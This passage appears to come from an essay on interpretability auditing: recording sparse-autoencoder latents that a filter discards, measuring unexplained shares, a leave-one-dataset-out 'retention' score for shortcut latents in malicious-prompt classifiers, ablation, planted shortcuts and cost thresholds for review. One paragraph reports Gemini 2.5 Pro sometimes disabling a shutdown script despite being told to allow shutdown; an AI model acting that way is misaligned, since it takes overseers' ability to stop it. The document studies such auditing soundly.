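A more serious objection is that raw output doesn't help if nobody reads it. The agents in *AuditBench* often failed to use accurate evidence that was in plain view. Recording why each item was hidden at least makes the hidden items searchable.

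*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that does this for the latents of one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It has five categories: well explained, noisy, arbitrarily split between two latents, and two kinds whose automatic description misses a pattern. The user labels some latents by hand, and a classifier labels the rest. The display marks tentative labels, and the user can move the thresholds and undo each batch of automatic labels.

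Three experts spent about two hours each on the task, at between half a minute and just over a minute per label. Each ended up with between 7,100 and 7,600 latents in the noisy category, of which they had labelled only 16 to 25 by hand. Kim and colleagues then checked the results against 233 latents that one of the paper's authors had labelled more slowly with a language model's help:

| Method | Noisy latents labelled noisy | Well-explained latents labelled well explained |
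|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, no human labels | 10% | 84% |
| One expert plus a classifier | 67–87% | 55–75% |

The experts' sessions caught much more noise but also lost more good latents. These rates probably don't hold for the whole dictionary, because the 233 latents were unusually difficult and the reference labels were one person's judgment. Most of the errors in these sessions came from the classifier. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the automatic labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. A tool should therefore record who or what made each decision and why.

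A tool should also distinguish latents that look incoherent from latents that had no effect when removed. The experts labelled a latent noisy when they saw no pattern in its examples, and nobody ablated it. Even the judgment that a latent looks incoherent can change on a second look. One expert judged "missing" an inadequate description of a latent because few examples fitted it. The expert later noticed that the examples expressed the idea through phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision.

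### Report what the tool leaves unexplained

A list of hidden items covers only what the tool captured, so the display should also give the share the tool failed to explain. ICON reports this share for a list of concepts, and the residual dictionary goes further by trying to make the unexplained part readable.

The work required depends on the method. On simulated images, Rane and colleagues found that ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled examples, while the closest alternative needed about 5,000 to match it. A residual dictionary takes more work to interpret because, as Wu and Che note, its latents come with no descriptions from earlier models, so someone has to explain and check each one.

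Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found it unclear what a lower but non-zero reconstruction error meant, or how much error was acceptable (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). A figure such as "20% unexplained" has the same problem. Comparing the figure across groups of inputs would be more useful. If 20% is unexplained on ordinary films and 60% on the 2% of films that carry a tag, the overall figure is only 20.8%, but an engineer who compares the two groups will know to look at the tagged films.

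### Hold out each dataset in turn

An auditor with thousands of hidden items needs a quick way to choose which to examine first. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes one for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a linear classifier to detect the malicious ones from a language model's activations. On new prompts from the same datasets, the classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the classifier could often get the answer by recognising the dataset.

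To find the latents responsible, Fomin trained the same kind of classifier on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Let $w_j$ be the weight of latent $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The retention of the latent is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A latent with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If the retention is near zero or negative, the latent's usefulness depends on one dataset. Fomin counts anything below 0.5 as a shortcut.

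Suppose the knee films come from three hospitals, and a latent for the tag has a weight of 2.0 in a classifier trained on all of them. The weight is 1.9 when the classifier is retrained without the first hospital's films, 2.1 without the second's, and 0.1 without the third's. The latent's retention is therefore 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, which suggests that it predicts the grade only because of something about the third hospital's films.

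Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, Fomin found 14 shortcuts (28%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma 3 27B. Moving the cut-off for counting a latent as a shortcut from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Llama's share from 14% to 56%. A simpler check, which compares how often a latent fires on malicious and harmless prompts, would have missed six of Llama's 14. Shortcuts were more common further down the ranking, making up 25% of the top 20 latents and 43% of the top 200. A display of only the top 20 would therefore show about five shortcuts and leave out about 80.

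The method would miss a cue that all the datasets share. If all three hospitals put the same tag on their Grade 2 films, the tag's latent would keep its weight. The method would probably also miss a rare cue, because the classifier's training penalises large weights and a latent that seldom fires is unlikely to get one. It also provides little evidence about a hidden objective, since the weights belong to a separate classifier and not to the language model.

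It can also raise false alarms. Only one of the datasets contained attacks hidden in the output of software tools, so without that dataset, a latent that correctly detects such attacks could lose its weight and look like a shortcut.

Fomin also uses retention to clean up explanations. A latent's contribution to the classifier's score is usually its activity $z_j$ times its weight $w_j$, and the cleaned-up version multiplies this by its retention, giving $z_j w_j r_j$. This changed the top 20 latents for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The new list may be a better guide to the real signs of an attack, but it is a worse account of why the classifier flagged the prompt, because the classifier still uses the full weights. If the tag's latent contributed 3.0 to a score, its cleaned-up contribution would be 0.15. An auditor looking for shortcuts should instead put latents with high contributions and low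 retention at the top.

### Repeat the measurement, then ablate

When the engineer repeats a measurement to rule out random variation, she should include the films where the item first appeared, and then others that share whatever looks relevant. A rare cue might be absent from an entirely new random sample, and she would then wrongly conclude that the item was noise.

If the item reappears, she can ablate it and compare the effect with removing something else of the same size. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, and accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Ten random removals of the same size changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the drop depended on which directions were removed. The 1.75-point average also hid large differences between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one and falling by 34.4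 on another. Ablation results should therefore be broken down by group.

The strongest objection to this step is that ablation can miss redundant features. In Fomin's results, removing all 14 shortcut latents from the classifier lowered its average score on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other latents compensated. An auditor who used ablation to decide what to delete would therefore have deleted all 14.

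Ablating larger groups may help, but the 819 discards in the earlier invented example contain about 335,000 pairs, so she would have to guess which ones belong together. Editing the input avoids this problem, because pasting the tag onto a film tests every route from the tag to the grade at once. But she has to suspect the tag first, and a discarded latent may give her the idea. An item that fails an ablation test should therefore stay in the record, with "no effect found" as its reason.

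Keeping everything also produces false alarms. Even if none of the 819 discards matters, about 41 will pass an ablation test at the 5% level, and repeating the test on new films should leave about two. The tool can keep untested items, but it should present an item as a finding only if it passes both tests.

Testing 819 discards takes at least 819 runs through the test films, plus the controls, so checks that take less work should come first. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. They found a harmless explanation without looking inside the network. The model's written reasoning showed confusion over two conflicting instructions, and when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

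### Plant shortcuts and sample the discards

Developers can measure a filter's erasure rate with planted shortcuts, but this is probably the most expensive step because each shortcut may need its own model. The result can also be quite uncertain. Even if the filter keeps all 20 planted shortcuts, its true erasure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

The makers should choose the filter's settings using one set of shortcuts and measure its erasure rate on a separate set. The International Network advises evaluators to use 70–80% of their test items for tuning and to keep the rest for the final result, and the same split would work here.

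Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones. The DeepMind team doesn't count models built for such experiments among its generally useful research settings, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that do not generalise. The true erasure rate for natural shortcuts is therefore probably at least as high as the measured one. A high measured rate is a good reason to reject the filter, but a low one is only mildly reassuring. The makers can make the test harder by weakening the shortcut until it changes only borderline answers, or by mixing in ordinary training data, which made the traces of planted training much fainter in earlier experiments.

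A random sample of the discards can reveal evidence that nobody thought to plant. One of the experts who tried *DECODE* asked for such a sample, drawn from the latents that the classifier had labelled confidently. Reviewing 50 discards at a minute each takes less than an hour.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, has a similar rule for model evaluations. Developers who sign up agree to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five would be far too few to check a filter, because even if all five were junk, up to 45% of the discards could still be real evidence, at 95% confidence.

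Reviewers may also fail to recognise evidence of a shortcut. The tool's makers can measure this by seeding the sample with discarded items from planted shortcuts and counting how many the reviewer notices. They can also mix in items that the filter kept, without marking which are which, so that the reviewer doesn't dismiss an item just because the filter did.

### Decide what is worth reading

A reviewer can't read everything. At a minute per latent and the $70 an hour that the *DECODE* experts earned, rereading one expert's pile of noisy latents would take about 120 hours and cost more than $8,000, and that covers a single layer of one model. She should review an item when

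$$p\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the item is real evidence, $L$ is the loss from missing it, and $c$ is the burden of reviewing it, including any false alarms that follow. $L$ is small if other visible items would reveal the same shortcut.

The invented filter dropped 819 latents, of which 16, or about 2%, carried shortcuts. Reading one latent costs $1.17. If one in 20 leads to an hour of further work, that adds an average of $3.50 per latent, for a total of $4.67. Suppose that missing a shortcut latent costs a researcher $100 in wasted effort, while missing one in an audit before a hospital deploys the model costs $50,000 in wrong diagnoses and repairs.

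| | Research display | Audit before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing one item | $4.67 | $4.67 |
| Cost of missing a real one | $100 | $50,000 |
| Review if the probability exceeds | 4.7% | 0.009% |
| Expected loss from skipping an item at 2% | $2 | $1,000 |
| Decision at 2% | Leave it hidden | Read it |

The researcher is right to leave the filter's discards hidden, even though the auditor is right to spend about $3,800 reading all the same discards. A single default threshold would either waste the researcher's time or expose patients to a shortcut that the auditor could have found. Even if each follow-up in the audit took ten hours instead of one, the auditor's threshold would still be below 0.1%. The Commission's code includes a similar general principle, that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

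The thresholds also determine what a clean random sample can justify. By the rule of $3/n$, about 64 blanks are enough to show that the hit rate is below the researcher's threshold. The auditor would need about 32,000, more latents than the whole dictionary contains. At that threshold, she can use a sample to find problems but not to justify skipping the rest.

The rule is unreliable if its inputs are wrong. If a reviewer recognises only half of the real evidence she reads, reviewing is worth half as much and both thresholds double. The probability $p$ is hard to estimate for a new kind of shortcut, and the harm from missing a hidden objective could be so large that, under the rule, the auditor should read everything.

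When she doesn't have time for that, she should rank the items by $pL/c$ and read from the top. Suppose she has two hours and, according to the recorded reasons, 100 of the 819 discards fire only on one hospital's films. If those 100 include 10 of the 16 shortcut latents, she finds all 10 in 100 minutes, while 100 discards chosen at random would contain about two. She should spend the remaining 20 minutes on a random sample of the other 719, because the ranking is also a filter and may be wrong.
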